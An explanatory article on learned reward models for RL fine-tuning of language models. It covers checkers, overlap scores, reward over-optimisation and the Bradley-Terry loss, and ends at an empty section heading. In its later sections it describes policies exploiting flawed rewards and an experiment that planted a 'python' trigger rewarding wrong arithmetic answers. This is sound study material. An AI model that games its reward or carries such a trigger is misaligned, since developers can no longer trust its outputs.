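# Learned reward models for scoring language-model completions in reinforcement learning

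## Where the reward comes from when a language model is fine-tuned

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a reply, and returns a number that estimates how good the reply is. Developers use these numbers in reinforcement learning, in which a system makes attempts, receives a score for each and shifts towards whatever scored well. They used reward models to train the chat assistants that became widely known from 2022 onwards, because nobody has a formula for a helpful explanation or a good summary. People can usually recognise one when they read it, and a reward model is an attempt to capture that judgement in a form a computer can apply millions of times.

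### Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text, often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate text, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A user or developer supplies the opening text, called the prompt, and the model writes the rest, called the completion.

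Pretraining sets these probabilities by having the model predict the next token in web pages, books and code. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, puts the usual amount at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more. The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert gives the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was" as an example. The pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to list the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, made by training that same model further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

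Supervised fine-tuning is usually the first step after pretraining. Developers collect prompts with demonstrations of good answers, and training raises the probability of those answers token by token, much as in pretraining. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes two problems with relying on this imitation alone. The training objective doesn't distinguish important departures from a demonstration, such as a made-up fact, from trivial ones, such as a different synonym. It also pushes the model to reproduce the poor demonstrations along with the good ones. A score for the finished text can distinguish a made-up fact from a harmless change of wording.

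### One turn of the loop

Reinforcement learning normally starts from the fine-tuned model. In this setting the model is called the policy, meaning a probability distribution over completions for each prompt. Developers often keep a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference policy, to measure how far the policy has drifted from it.

In each turn of training, the policy generates several completions to the same prompt, and a scorer gives each one a reward. An update to the policy then makes completions that scored above the average for their prompt more probable and those that scored below it less probable. A completion's advantage is its reward minus that average. Many recipes also subtract a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy. The updated policy then generates new completions, and the next turn begins.

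A small example will serve from here to the end. The prompt is "Name the moons of Mars and the year they were discovered", and the right answer is Phobos and Deimos, 1877. Suppose the policy writes five completions:

| Name used below | Completion |
|---|---|
| Fully correct | "The moons of Mars are Phobos and Deimos, discovered in 1877." |
| Wrong year | "The moons of Mars are Phobos and Deimos, discovered in 1867." |
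| Hedged | "I'm not certain, but I believe they are Phobos and Deimos, discovered in 1877." |
| "I don't know" | "I don't know." |
| Confidently wrong | "The moons of Mars are Io and Europa, discovered in 1610." |

Io and Europa are moons of Jupiter, so the confidently wrong completion has nothing right in it, although it reads as smoothly as the fully correct one.

Now suppose the scorer gives 1 to the fully correct and hedged completions and 0 to the other three. The average is 0.4, so the first two each have an advantage of +0.6, and the wrong-year completion, "I don't know" and the confidently wrong completion each have −0.4. This scoring treats admitting ignorance the same as inventing an answer, and it doesn't penalize hedging if the answer is right. The update uses no other information about quality, so a different scorer would train a different model from the same five completions.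 Because each completion gets only one number, the update makes the whole wrong-year completion less likely, including what it gets right about the moons.

### A person, a program or a learned model

The most direct way to score completions is to have a person grade them. People can grade anything they can understand and judge, including all five Mars completions, a poem or an apology. But in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) called direct human scoring "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The same problem arises with text. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran each policy through 2 million completions, but their largest collections held only about 60,000 human judgments.

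People are also inconsistent. Ziegler and colleagues found that their labellers struggled to give consistent absolute scores, so they asked them to pick the best of four completions instead. Even then, on two of the tasks, the researchers themselves agreed only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Some of the disagreement is presumably carelessness, but much of it must come from completions that are about equally good.

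A rule-based checker is a program that applies a fixed test. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives the example of a prompt asking for the sum of all primes below 20. The checker extracts the final answer from the completion, compares it with 77, and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. If the prompt asks for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the checker runs the function on inputs whose outputs are known. Usually the function must pass every test to receive a reward of 1, though some developers give a reward in proportion to the number of tests passed. The prompt doesn't need to have a single right answer, since many different programs can pass the same tests.

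Checkers can also grade agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks in software, by inspecting the state the agent leaves behind. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires every task to have a checker that returns 0 on the starting state and 1 on a reference finished state. It then tests and repairs the checkers in a separate stage, because a checker can agree with the reference state and still fail to capture what the instruction asked for.

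For the Mars prompt, a program that checks for "Phobos", "Deimos" and "1877" would give exactly the 1s and 0s above, but it cannot detect the hedge. Lambert contrasts the arithmetic prompt with a request to explain opportunity cost. No short program could grade answers to that request, where what matters is clarity, completeness and helpfulness.

A reward model fills this gap. Lambert's *Reward Modeling* describes it as taking the place of the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning. It learns how to score from training data, whereas a video game awards points by rules its programmers fixed. Developers typically collect judgments of which of two completions to the same prompt is better, and train the network so that the preferred completion tends to get the higher score. The trained model can then score any text without further human work. It could rank the five Mars completions, placing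 the one with the wrong year between the fully correct one and the confidently wrong one.

A learned reward model's score depends on what the model has learned. It is an estimate of true quality, which is what the developers want to reward, and where the two differ, training optimises the policy for the estimate. Lambert therefore lists over-optimisation as the main difficulty with learned rewards. For checkable rewards, he says the main worry is whether the gains carry over to other tasks.

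### From video clips to InstructGPT

Learned rewards came to language models from games and robotics. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a program playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, asked which clip was better, and fitted a reward to the answers. People judged less than 1% of the program's experience, and about an hour of their judgments was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to text, using a version of the language model GPT-2. They trained one model to continue passages in a given style with 5,000 judgments, and people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time. Their summarisation models, however, became "smart copiers" that copied whole sentences from the source, perhaps because some labellers took copying as a quick sign of accuracy.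 Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labellers more closely and gathered 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Readers preferred the summaries from their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only been trained to imitate such summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to a wide range of instructions. The team hired 40 contractors, fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings for 33,000 and ran reinforcement learning on 31,000. The contractors preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, although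 the InstructGPT models still made up facts and could "give long hedging answers to simple questions".

### Learned rewards in late 2026

InstructGPT's sequence of demonstrations, reward model and reinforcement learning remained the standard for a few years, then became less central as checkable rewards succeeded. OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 owed their skill in mathematics and code largely to reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and the rest of the industry soon adopted it. By October 2026, *HarnessRL* (2026) could call it "a standard recipe", now for agent tasks as well as mathematics and code.

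Reinforcement learning has also grown relative to pretraining. In his December lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) compares the computing time developers used for each on the same model. Reinforcement learning took about 5% as much as pretraining for DeepSeek R1 and more than 170% as much for Beam, a model released in October 2026. The big runs now train agents across roughly a million environments. Developers still use human preferences, but in his March talk Lambert described them as evolving far more slowly and outside the industry's main attention.

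Developers combine programmatic checks with learned judgment, and the clearest public evidence of this comes from technical reports on models whose weights anyone can download. *GLM-5* (2026) describes all-or-nothing rewards for mathematics, science and code, and more than 10,000 checkable software tasks for agents. For writing, translation, role-play and general questions, it describes a mixture of rules, reward models that return a single number, and generative graders, which are language models that write out their assessments. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Single-number reward models give a steady signal efficiently but are easier for the policy to exploit than generative graders, whose assessments vary more from one reading to the next.

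Learned judges are also used in subjects where answers seem easy to check by rule. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses fixed rules for logic, code and instruction-following, but uses a model to check answers in science and mathematics. In a test over 450 training steps, this beat a standard rule-based mathematics checker by 2.0% on average. A likely reason is that rules reject some correct answers written in an unexpected form.

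The field has changed most in the area where reward models began. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that its developers gave up conventional single-number reward models altogether. For tasks that are hard to check, they use the policy itself as a generative grader that works from rubrics, which are lists of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds signs of similar criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, but notes that developers often document such practices only in part. Learned judgment thus remains in use even as conventional reward models become less common, and its problems remain too. *HarnessRL* reports that rubric rewards can become unreliable as training goes on, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a strong dependence on the quality of whatever model applies the rubric.

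*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* also points out that even when an answer can be verified, a developer must decide what to reward and by how much. Anyone can look up the answer to the Mars prompt, but the developer still has to choose a reward for the completion with the wrong year and decide whether "I don't know" should earn more than answering Io and Europa.

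## Why the reward must cover any completion the model may write

If the Mars prompt were a multiple-choice question, its rewards would fit in a table. Suppose the policy must answer with one letter: A for Phobos and Deimos in 1877, B for the same moons in 1867, C for Io and Europa in 1610, or D for "I don't know". The developer assigns these answers rewards of, say, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0.2, and the scorer looks up the reward for whichever letter the policy produces. People may disagree about the numbers, but the table covers every possible answer. If the policy picks the letters with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, its expected reward is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.57. Training can change only these probabilities, so the developer can check every possible reward before training starts.

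### Too many completions to list

Free text removes that guarantee. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^20, or 10^100, strings of 20 tokens, which is roughly the length of the fully correct Mars completion. Most of these strings are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each position, the table would need 10^20 entries, and a program that scored a billion completions every second would take more than 3,000 years to fill it. Reasoning models also write far longer texts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a limit of 32,768 tokens per completion for most of the training of its first model, R1-Zero, which allows 10^163,840 strings at the same vocabulary size.

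There are also many ways to word a correct answer. Two orders for the moons' names, five ways of introducing them, four ways of saying that someone discovered them and three places to put the year give 120 correct sentences. Adding a remark that Asaph Hall made the discovery, in any of a hundred wordings, brings the total to 12,000. A developer could fill the table with completions the policy has already written, but most new completions would have no entry, because longer sampled sentences seldom recur word for word.

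### Matching against a reference answer

The simplest substitute for the table is to store one correct answer, called the reference, and give a reward of 1 to any completion that matches it exactly. Exact matching fails on trivial differences. In an example from *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation* (2023), the reference is "8 September 2010" and the completion is a sentence that gives the date as "September 8, 2010", so a word-for-word comparison finds no match. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) sorted the failures of exact matching by cause. In 50.3% of them, the answer meant the same as the reference but was worded differently. Another 20.6% came from questions that require a list, and 15.0% from answers that were more or less specific than the reference.

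Searching for the reference inside the completion accepts more phrasings, but it also accepts "The moons are not Phobos and Deimos." Developers of mathematics checkers write rules for equivalent forms, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four such checkers on rewrites that are mathematically identical to the reference by construction. The checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites, and a full stop or a new line at the end often caused a rejection. One checker also wrongly accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000, because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%.

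Real completions cause similar trouble. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) points to answers in different units, and *TinyV* (2025) identifies ordinary language in the answer or the reference as the main cause of wrongful rejections. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that rule-based checkers accept 86% to 93% of correct answers in mathematics but only 35% to 58% in general science. In one audit of 226,000 rejected completions, 38.5% were correct. Better rules can fix many of these errors, and developers can also reduce them by restricting the answer's form. R1-Zero, for example, had to put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a specified format, such as a box, where a program could find it. This brings free text closer to multiple choice, but it only works if the part that matters is short and has a standard form, so it doesn't work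 for an explanation of opportunity cost.

### Counting shared words

Overlap scores avoid the all-or-nothing test by measuring how much of the wording a completion shares with the reference. ROUGE, long a standard score for summaries, counts how many of the reference's words or short word sequences appear in the completion. Take the fully correct Mars completion as the reference. It has 11 words, and the simplest version of ROUGE, which counts single words, gives these results:

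| Completion | Reference words it contains |
|---|---|
| Fully correct | 11 of 11 |
| Wrong year | 10 of 11 |
| Confidently wrong | 8 of 11 |
| Hedged | 7 of 11 |
| "I don't know" | 0 of 11 |

The average is 7.2 words, so the confidently wrong completion has a positive advantage and the hedged one has a negative advantage. Updating the model on these scores would make it more likely to write Io and Europa and less likely to write a correct answer. Counting pairs of adjacent words instead puts the hedged completion ahead, by 6 pairs to 5. But "Asaph Hall found Phobos and Deimos in 1877" contains only 3 of the pairs, so it still scores below the answer with the wrong moons.

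Experiments on summaries showed the same weakness. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) compared ROUGE with human judgments of 2,500 summaries. Averaged over many documents, ROUGE ranked summarisation systems reliably, but it could hardly identify which individual summaries people liked, and reinforcement learning needs individual scores. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE agreed with their labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained only by imitation, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from their model trained on human feedback. Their reward models still agreed with the labellers 62% of the time on the latter. ROUGE's agreement probably fell because people preferred the trained model's summaries to the references, and once a policy writes better than the reference, being closer to the reference no longer makes a summary better.

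Overlap scores can still work much better than this history suggests. In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) used BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts how many of the completion's word sequences appear in one or more references and penalises completions that are too short. BLEU with five references agreed with users' judgements of pairs of chatbot answers 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for a strong reward model with 8 billion parameters and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. The team then trained models with each score as the reward. For one model with 7 billion parameters, the average over four benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.6 with BLEU and to 45.9 with the reward model.

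That is a counter-example to the claim that open-ended tasks need a learned reward, but it depends on good references. With a single reference from a weak model, agreement fell to 60.9%, below the length rule. BLEU also did poorly on mathematics, where equivalent answers can look very different. Chang and colleagues also trained only briefly, on 40,000 scored completions (eight for each of 5,000 prompts), so the policy had little opportunity to find bad text that shares words with a reference.

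A language model can handle paraphrase by comparing meanings instead of words, but a completion may also contain claims that the reference doesn't mention. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026) separates correct answers with valid elaboration from correct answers with invented additions. Suppose a completion names Phobos and Deimos and gives 1877 as the year of their discovery, but credits Galileo with it. If the reference doesn't mention Galileo, the comparing model needs outside information to catch the error, such as the fact that he died in 1642. The comparing model is then itself a learned scorer that has to handle whatever the policy writes.

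### Paying people to score every completion

People could score every sample themselves, but this would be slow and expensive. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate of about three minutes per human evaluation, or $0.75 at $15 an hour. Stiennon and colleagues trained each policy on a million completions. At that rate, scoring one run by hand would take 50,000 hours, a year's work for 25 people, and cost $750,000. Collecting their comparisons took thousands of hours, but the reward model trained on them could score any number of runs.

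A large developer could afford $750,000. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a contract of about $500,000 for human comparisons as small. The delay is harder to get around. R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 completions, about 5.3 million in all. Rules scored them, but a hundred people spending three minutes on each would have needed 333 eight-hour days. The policy wrote its completions in rounds of 8,192, so training would have paused for about four hours after each round while people scored them. Lambert's example contract delivers its data in weekly batches. A second run, for example with a different learning rate, would produce different completions, which would take another year to score.

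### Why not imitate good answers instead?

This difficulty arises because the reward must score whatever the policy writes. Supervised fine-tuning avoids it because people write the answers and the model only imitates them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Goldberg (2023) asked why anyone would go beyond supervised fine-tuning and discussed three arguments, the last of which he credits to a talk by John Schulman of OpenAI. Goldberg uses "reinforcement learning" broadly, for any method that learns from an external score.

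The diversity argument is that a question can be validly answered in many different wordings, but imitation penalises the model for every departure from the one it was given. Goldberg was unconvinced because supervised fine-tuning works well in practice.

He found an argument about negative feedback more convincing. A model trained on demonstrations sees right answers but is never told that one of its own answers is wrong. This matters a great deal in learning theory, because a careless or hostile teacher who chooses all the examples can leave out the ones that would expose a mistaken rule. A learner who can propose answers will find the mistake if the teacher marks them honestly.

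Goldberg's main argument concerns questions that a model must answer from what it has already learned. The people who write demonstrations don't know what that includes. If the model already associates Mars with Phobos and Deimos, a demonstration that names these moons teaches it to use that association. If it doesn't, it may memorise this one answer, or it may learn more generally to give names and dates confidently whether or not it has any basis for them. Scoring the model's own answers discourages this, because invented answers are usually wrong and earn low rewards. Rewards can also favour "I don't know" over a wrong guess, though Goldberg warned that such rewards are hard to set.

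One objection in the replies was that fine-tuning usually changes all of a model's weights, so a demonstration can teach the missing fact as well as the habit of answering, much as pretraining does. Another reader answered that a model taught the populations of some countries still doesn't know the populations of the others, and may now be more likely to make them up. An objection that is harder to answer came from a figure in the InstructGPT paper, where models trained only on demonstrations invented facts less often than those that also went through reinforcement learning. A defender replied that the figure pools models of different sizes, and that the model trained only on demonstrations did better only at 175 billion parameters, by a small margin. Even so, the models clearly still invented facts after reinforcement learning. Goldberg says his main argument "provably holds", but it rests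 on an empirical premise about what models generalise from demonstrations, and his essay offers no experiment to support it.

A model can learn from preferences directly, with an ordinary supervised loss and no reinforcement learning. Lambert's course devotes a lecture to one such method, direct preference optimisation. So Goldberg's arguments don't show that a separate reward model is necessary, but they do give good reasons for judging the model's own answers, including its mistakes. A scorer that judges those answers during training has to handle mistakes that no demonstrator would have thought to write.

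### Which errors matter

No scorer could be right about all 10^100 strings, and none needs to be. A policy's expected reward is the sum, over all completions, of each one's probability times its reward. An error on a completion that the policy writes once in a billion times hardly changes the sum. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, worked out what this means for training. They studied a simplified policy with a single prompt, in which each completion y has a list of numerical features, φ(y), and a score called a logit. A higher logit means a higher probability relative to the other completions. Their Proposition 1 gives the rate at which y's logit changes as training follows the exact gradient:

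π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + the sum, over every other completion z, of π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩

Here π(y) is the probability of y, A(y) is its advantage, ‖φ(y)‖² is the squared length of its feature vector, and ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ measures how similar the features of z and y are. The first term is the effect of y's own reward. The remaining terms are spillover from other completions, since rewarding one completion also raises others that resemble it.

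The formula shows why many errors do little harm. Suppose the average reward is 0.4 and the reward model gives the confidently wrong completion 0.2 when it deserves 0. The advantage is negative either way, so the completion's own term still lowers its probability. The advantage also stays negative, because in this setting the average reward never falls during training. Shang and colleagues therefore call errors below the initial average generally benign, with two exceptions. The completion might be the best one, in which case the policy misses it, or it might resemble highly rewarded completions so closely that the spillover raises its probability anyway.

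Improbable completions also matter little at first, since π(y) multiplies the first term. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on real language models that fits this pattern. Egashira and colleagues deliberately rewarded wrong answers to arithmetic tasks if they contained a trigger, such as the word "python". The damage depended on the trigger's advantage multiplied by how often the policy used it at the start. With "python" as the trigger, the share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the false reward.

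Proposition 2 turns the point about improbable completions into a guarantee. Imagine training two copies of the policy, one on the true reward and one on a flawed reward that differs from it only on some set of completions Z. Up to training time T, the probabilities that the two copies give to any group of completions will differ by at most ε, provided that

initial probability of Z ≤ 2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T))

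where Δ is the largest error in the flawed reward and B is the length of the longest feature list. The important part is T in the exponent. Set Δ and B to 1 and ask for the two copies to stay within 0.01 of each other. For one unit of training time, the completions with wrong rewards may start with a total probability of about one in 1.1 million. For two units, the limit is about one in 24 billion. This is a worst-case bound, and the two copies may stay close for much longer than it promises. But it gives no assurance that lasts for an unlimited amount of training.

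### How rare completions become common

The guarantee has to weaken over time because training changes the probabilities that made the errors harmless. Changes to each token's probability compound quickly over a whole completion. If a completion has 20 tokens and the policy gives each one a probability of 0.5, the whole completion has about one chance in a million. If training raises each probability to 0.97, the policy writes that completion more than half the time. This can begin before the policy has ever written the exact text, because of the spillover in Proposition 1. Rewards for confident, well-formatted answers also raise the probability of other such answers that nobody has scored yet.

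Overoptimisation can happen because an error that barely shows up in a test can decide the outcome of training. Suppose a reward model is exactly right on 999 of every 1,000 completions that the starting policy writes, with true rewards between 0 and 1. The other completion is a worthless string that deserves 0, but the reward model gives it 2. The average error is only 0.002, yet the policy with the highest expected reward under this model writes the worthless string every time. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general result that a reward model with a small error on its training data can still produce a policy with high regret. Regret is the gap in true reward between the policy that training produces and the best one available.

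A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore only a limited guide to the quality of the policy it will train. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls this an objective mismatch, because developers train reward models to predict which completion people prefer but want a good policy. Gupta and Joshi make a similar complaint about checkers, whose published error rates come almost entirely from fixed sets of completions, while the policy's completions keep changing.

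A KL penalty discourages the policy from moving far from a reference policy. Stiennon and colleagues used one partly to stop the policy from writing text too different from what the reward model had seen in training. But the penalty doesn't rule out large changes, and some developers update the reference policy during training. R1-Zero's developers replaced it with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps, so the penalty restrained each stretch of training but set no fixed limit on the total change.

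The reward therefore has to be right for any completion the policy may come to write during training. Most strings don't matter, since they will stay improbable however long training lasts. The scores also don't have to be exact, because a bad completion usually does no harm as long as its score is below average. But no dataset can cover all the relevant completions in advance, because which ones the policy comes to write depends partly on the reward itself, including its errors. Developers can reduce this problem by collecting comparisons on-policy, from the model they are training, which Lambert describes as particularly important. Even then, each batch of comparisons comes from the policy at one point in training, and the next round of training changes the policy again.

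## How a reward model is built and trained

A reward model has to score any text the policy might write. Developers therefore start with a pretrained language model, which already accepts any text, and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train the model until its scores agree with people's judgments.

### From next-token probabilities to one number

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Each layer updates the list using information from earlier tokens. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, the list has 2,048 numbers. When the model writes text, a final layer converts the last token's hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the next-token probabilities.

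A reward model needs only one score. Developers remove the final layer and put a much smaller linear layer in its place, which multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. *CRISP* (2026), a paper on reward models for culturally appropriate behaviour, gives the formula as

r(x, y) = w · h_last + b

where x is the prompt, y is the completion, h_last is the hidden state at the last token, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The sum can take any value, so the score has no upper or lower limit.

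To score the fully correct Mars completion, a program joins it to the prompt and runs the network over the whole text once, without generating anything. It keeps only the hidden state at the last token, which the linear layer turns into a score such as 1.2. These networks process text from left to right, so only the final hidden state can draw on the entire completion. The hidden state at "Deimos", for example, can't reflect the year, which comes later. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) mentions an exception for encoder models, which process text in both directions. Developers read the score of an encoder model from a special marker token instead.

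The new layer usually starts with random weights, so its first scores are meaningless. The developers of the *CRISP* models trained the new layer and the whole network beneath it. In *OR Else* (2026), a compressed Llama-3.2-1B stayed frozen, and only a small network on top of it, with about a million parameters, learned from 8,000 comparisons. Freezing saves computing time, but the score can then depend only on information already in the hidden states. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model from three to ten random starts and kept the one that did best on validation data, because the initial weights and the order of the data both affected the result.

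### Why start from a pretrained model

A network with entirely random weights would have to learn English from the comparisons, and 65,000 comparisons of summaries contain very little English next to the trillions of tokens in pretraining. A pretrained network already represents "Phobos and Deimos" and "Deimos and Phobos" in similar ways, and it may also encode the fact that Io orbits Jupiter. Because completions with similar meanings tend to have similar hidden states, a comparison that raises the score of one wording usually raises the scores of other, ungraded wordings too. Mistakes spread in the same way, so if labellers happen to favour long answers, the scores of ungraded long answers also rise.

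Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models only on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). The researchers also swapped the roles of the people in reference summaries. The larger model preferred the original 97.2% of the time, although a count of shared words would hardly distinguish the two versions.

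Pretraining also limits a reward model, because it can only penalise errors it can detect. If the policy has learned that the discovery was in 1877 and the reward model hasn't, the fully correct and wrong-year completions will get about the same score. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) recounts that Meta started Llama 2's reward models from checkpoints of the chat model so that they had the same knowledge. Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety.

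Ouyang and colleagues used a single reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, up to 175 billion, and found that the version of GPT-3 they started it from made little difference. A larger reward model could fit the comparisons better, but its training was less stable and it greatly increased the compute needed for reinforcement learning. The smaller reward model presumably lacked many facts that the largest policy had learned.

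### Collecting comparisons

Stiennon and colleagues described in detail how they gathered comparisons. For each Reddit post, they took two summaries from sources that included the current policy, earlier policies and the post's author. Before seeing the post, labellers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better.

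The labellers came from a freelancing site and two labelling companies. They began with paid training, in which they could compare some of their choices with the researchers'. The team kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Afterwards, 10% to 20% of each person's questions came from a shared pool, which let the team measure agreement, give feedback and dismiss the weakest labellers.

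Two labellers comparing the same pair of summaries chose the same one only 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers agreed with each other about as often, at 73%. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labellers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers who discussed the comparisons with each other reached about 95% agreement.

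Some pairs involve a trade-off between coverage and accuracy. In one post, a woman who had grown up without her mother was anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covered more of her worries but wrongly included doubts about trying on dresses. The other was accurate but covered only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the first summary and three chose the second.

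When the team took the majority view of three labellers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. But they usually paid for only one label per pair, to cover more pairs. Leaving out low-confidence labels, or labels from the labellers who agreed least with the others, generally made the reward model less accurate. Noisy labels still carry some information, and random errors tend to cancel out over many pairs.

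The instructions given to labellers also affect what a reward model learns. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they ranked completions for training the reward model, then reversed the priority for the final evaluation. Under the training instructions, a labeller could reasonably prefer the Mars completion with the wrong year to "I don't know".

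A comparison also doesn't record the reason for the choice. A labeller who prefers the fully correct Mars completion to the hedged one may like its confidence or its brevity, or may have had to pick one of two good answers, and the label is the same in each case. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this missing reason as a cause of failure in conventional reward models. A reward model can learn what people value only from patterns across many labels, and it tends to pick up surface features that happen to correlate with being preferred.

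### The Bradley-Terry loss

Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. The standard one comes from a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a positive strength p, and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability

P(i over j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

A reward model's score r can be negative, so the usual derivation, which Lambert sets out in full, defines the strength as e^r. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) then gives

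P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_i − r_j))) = σ(r_i − r_j)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training looks for the network weights that make the observed labels as probable as possible. The probability of a set of independent labels is a product, and taking the logarithm turns it into a sum. A minus sign then makes it a quantity to minimise, so the loss for one comparison is

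loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives the fully correct Mars completion 1.2 and the wrong-year completion 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the fully correct one is σ(1) = 0.73. If the labeller does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31. If the label is the other way round, the loss is −log 0.27 = 1.31. Other gaps give these values:

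| Gap between the scores | Predicted chance that the labeller prefers the higher-scoring completion | Loss if the labeller does | Loss if the labeller doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Each label widens or narrows the gap between the two scores, with a gradient equal in size to the probability that the reward model gave to the opposite label. At a gap of 1, the gradient's size is 0.27 for a label that favours the fully correct completion and 0.73 for a label against it. If 73 of 100 labellers prefer the fully correct completion, the gradients balance, because 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73. The gap therefore settles at about 1, the logarithm of the odds, 73 to 27.

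The gap between two completions' scores measures how reliably people prefer one, which can differ a lot from how much better it is. If labellers split 60 to 40 over a serious medical question, the best gap is only 0.41. If every labeller prefers a slightly tidier sentence, no finite gap minimises the loss, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. This helps explain why reward models overfit easily. Ouyang and colleagues found that training on their data more than once quickly worsened predictions on new comparisons, and a single pass is still the most common practice.

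The formula also assumes that all preferences fit on one scale. If labellers prefer A to B with probability 0.73 and B to C with the same probability, each pair's scores differ by 1. A and C then differ by 2, so the formula gives a probability of 0.88 that labellers prefer A to C. But a group of people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, for example when its members weigh accuracy and coverage differently, and no set of scores can reproduce that.

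### A score without a zero

Adding 10 to both scores in the Mars example makes them 11.2 and 10.2, but the gap is still 1, so the probability is still 0.73 and the loss is still 0.31. Each comparison involves two completions to the same prompt, so a constant added to every score for that prompt always cancels out, and the constant can be different for every prompt. *OR Else* states that the zero of the learned scale "is not identified". For example, the constant b in the formula for the linear layer is part of both scores and disappears when the loss subtracts one from the other, so the comparisons provide no information about what b should be.

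The sign or size of a completion's score therefore doesn't show whether the completion is good. If all the completions to a prompt are poor, comparisons can only identify the least poor. An answer about Mars that scores 1.2 also isn't necessarily better than a poem that scores 0.4, since no labeller compared them. The same network scores both, so its scores for similar prompts may well be on similar scales, but the loss doesn't enforce this.

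Developers can choose which score counts as zero after training. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations. A positive score then roughly means that a completion is better than a typical human-written one. But the same shift applies to every prompt, so it can't correct for differences between prompts.

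The lack of a fixed zero doesn't matter when an update uses advantages, because subtracting the average score for a prompt also removes the constant. It can cause problems when a developer combines learned scores with fixed rewards. For example, giving "I don't know" a fixed reward of 0 could place it above, below or among the other Mars completions, depending on where their scores happen to fall.

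### Rankings, ties and margins

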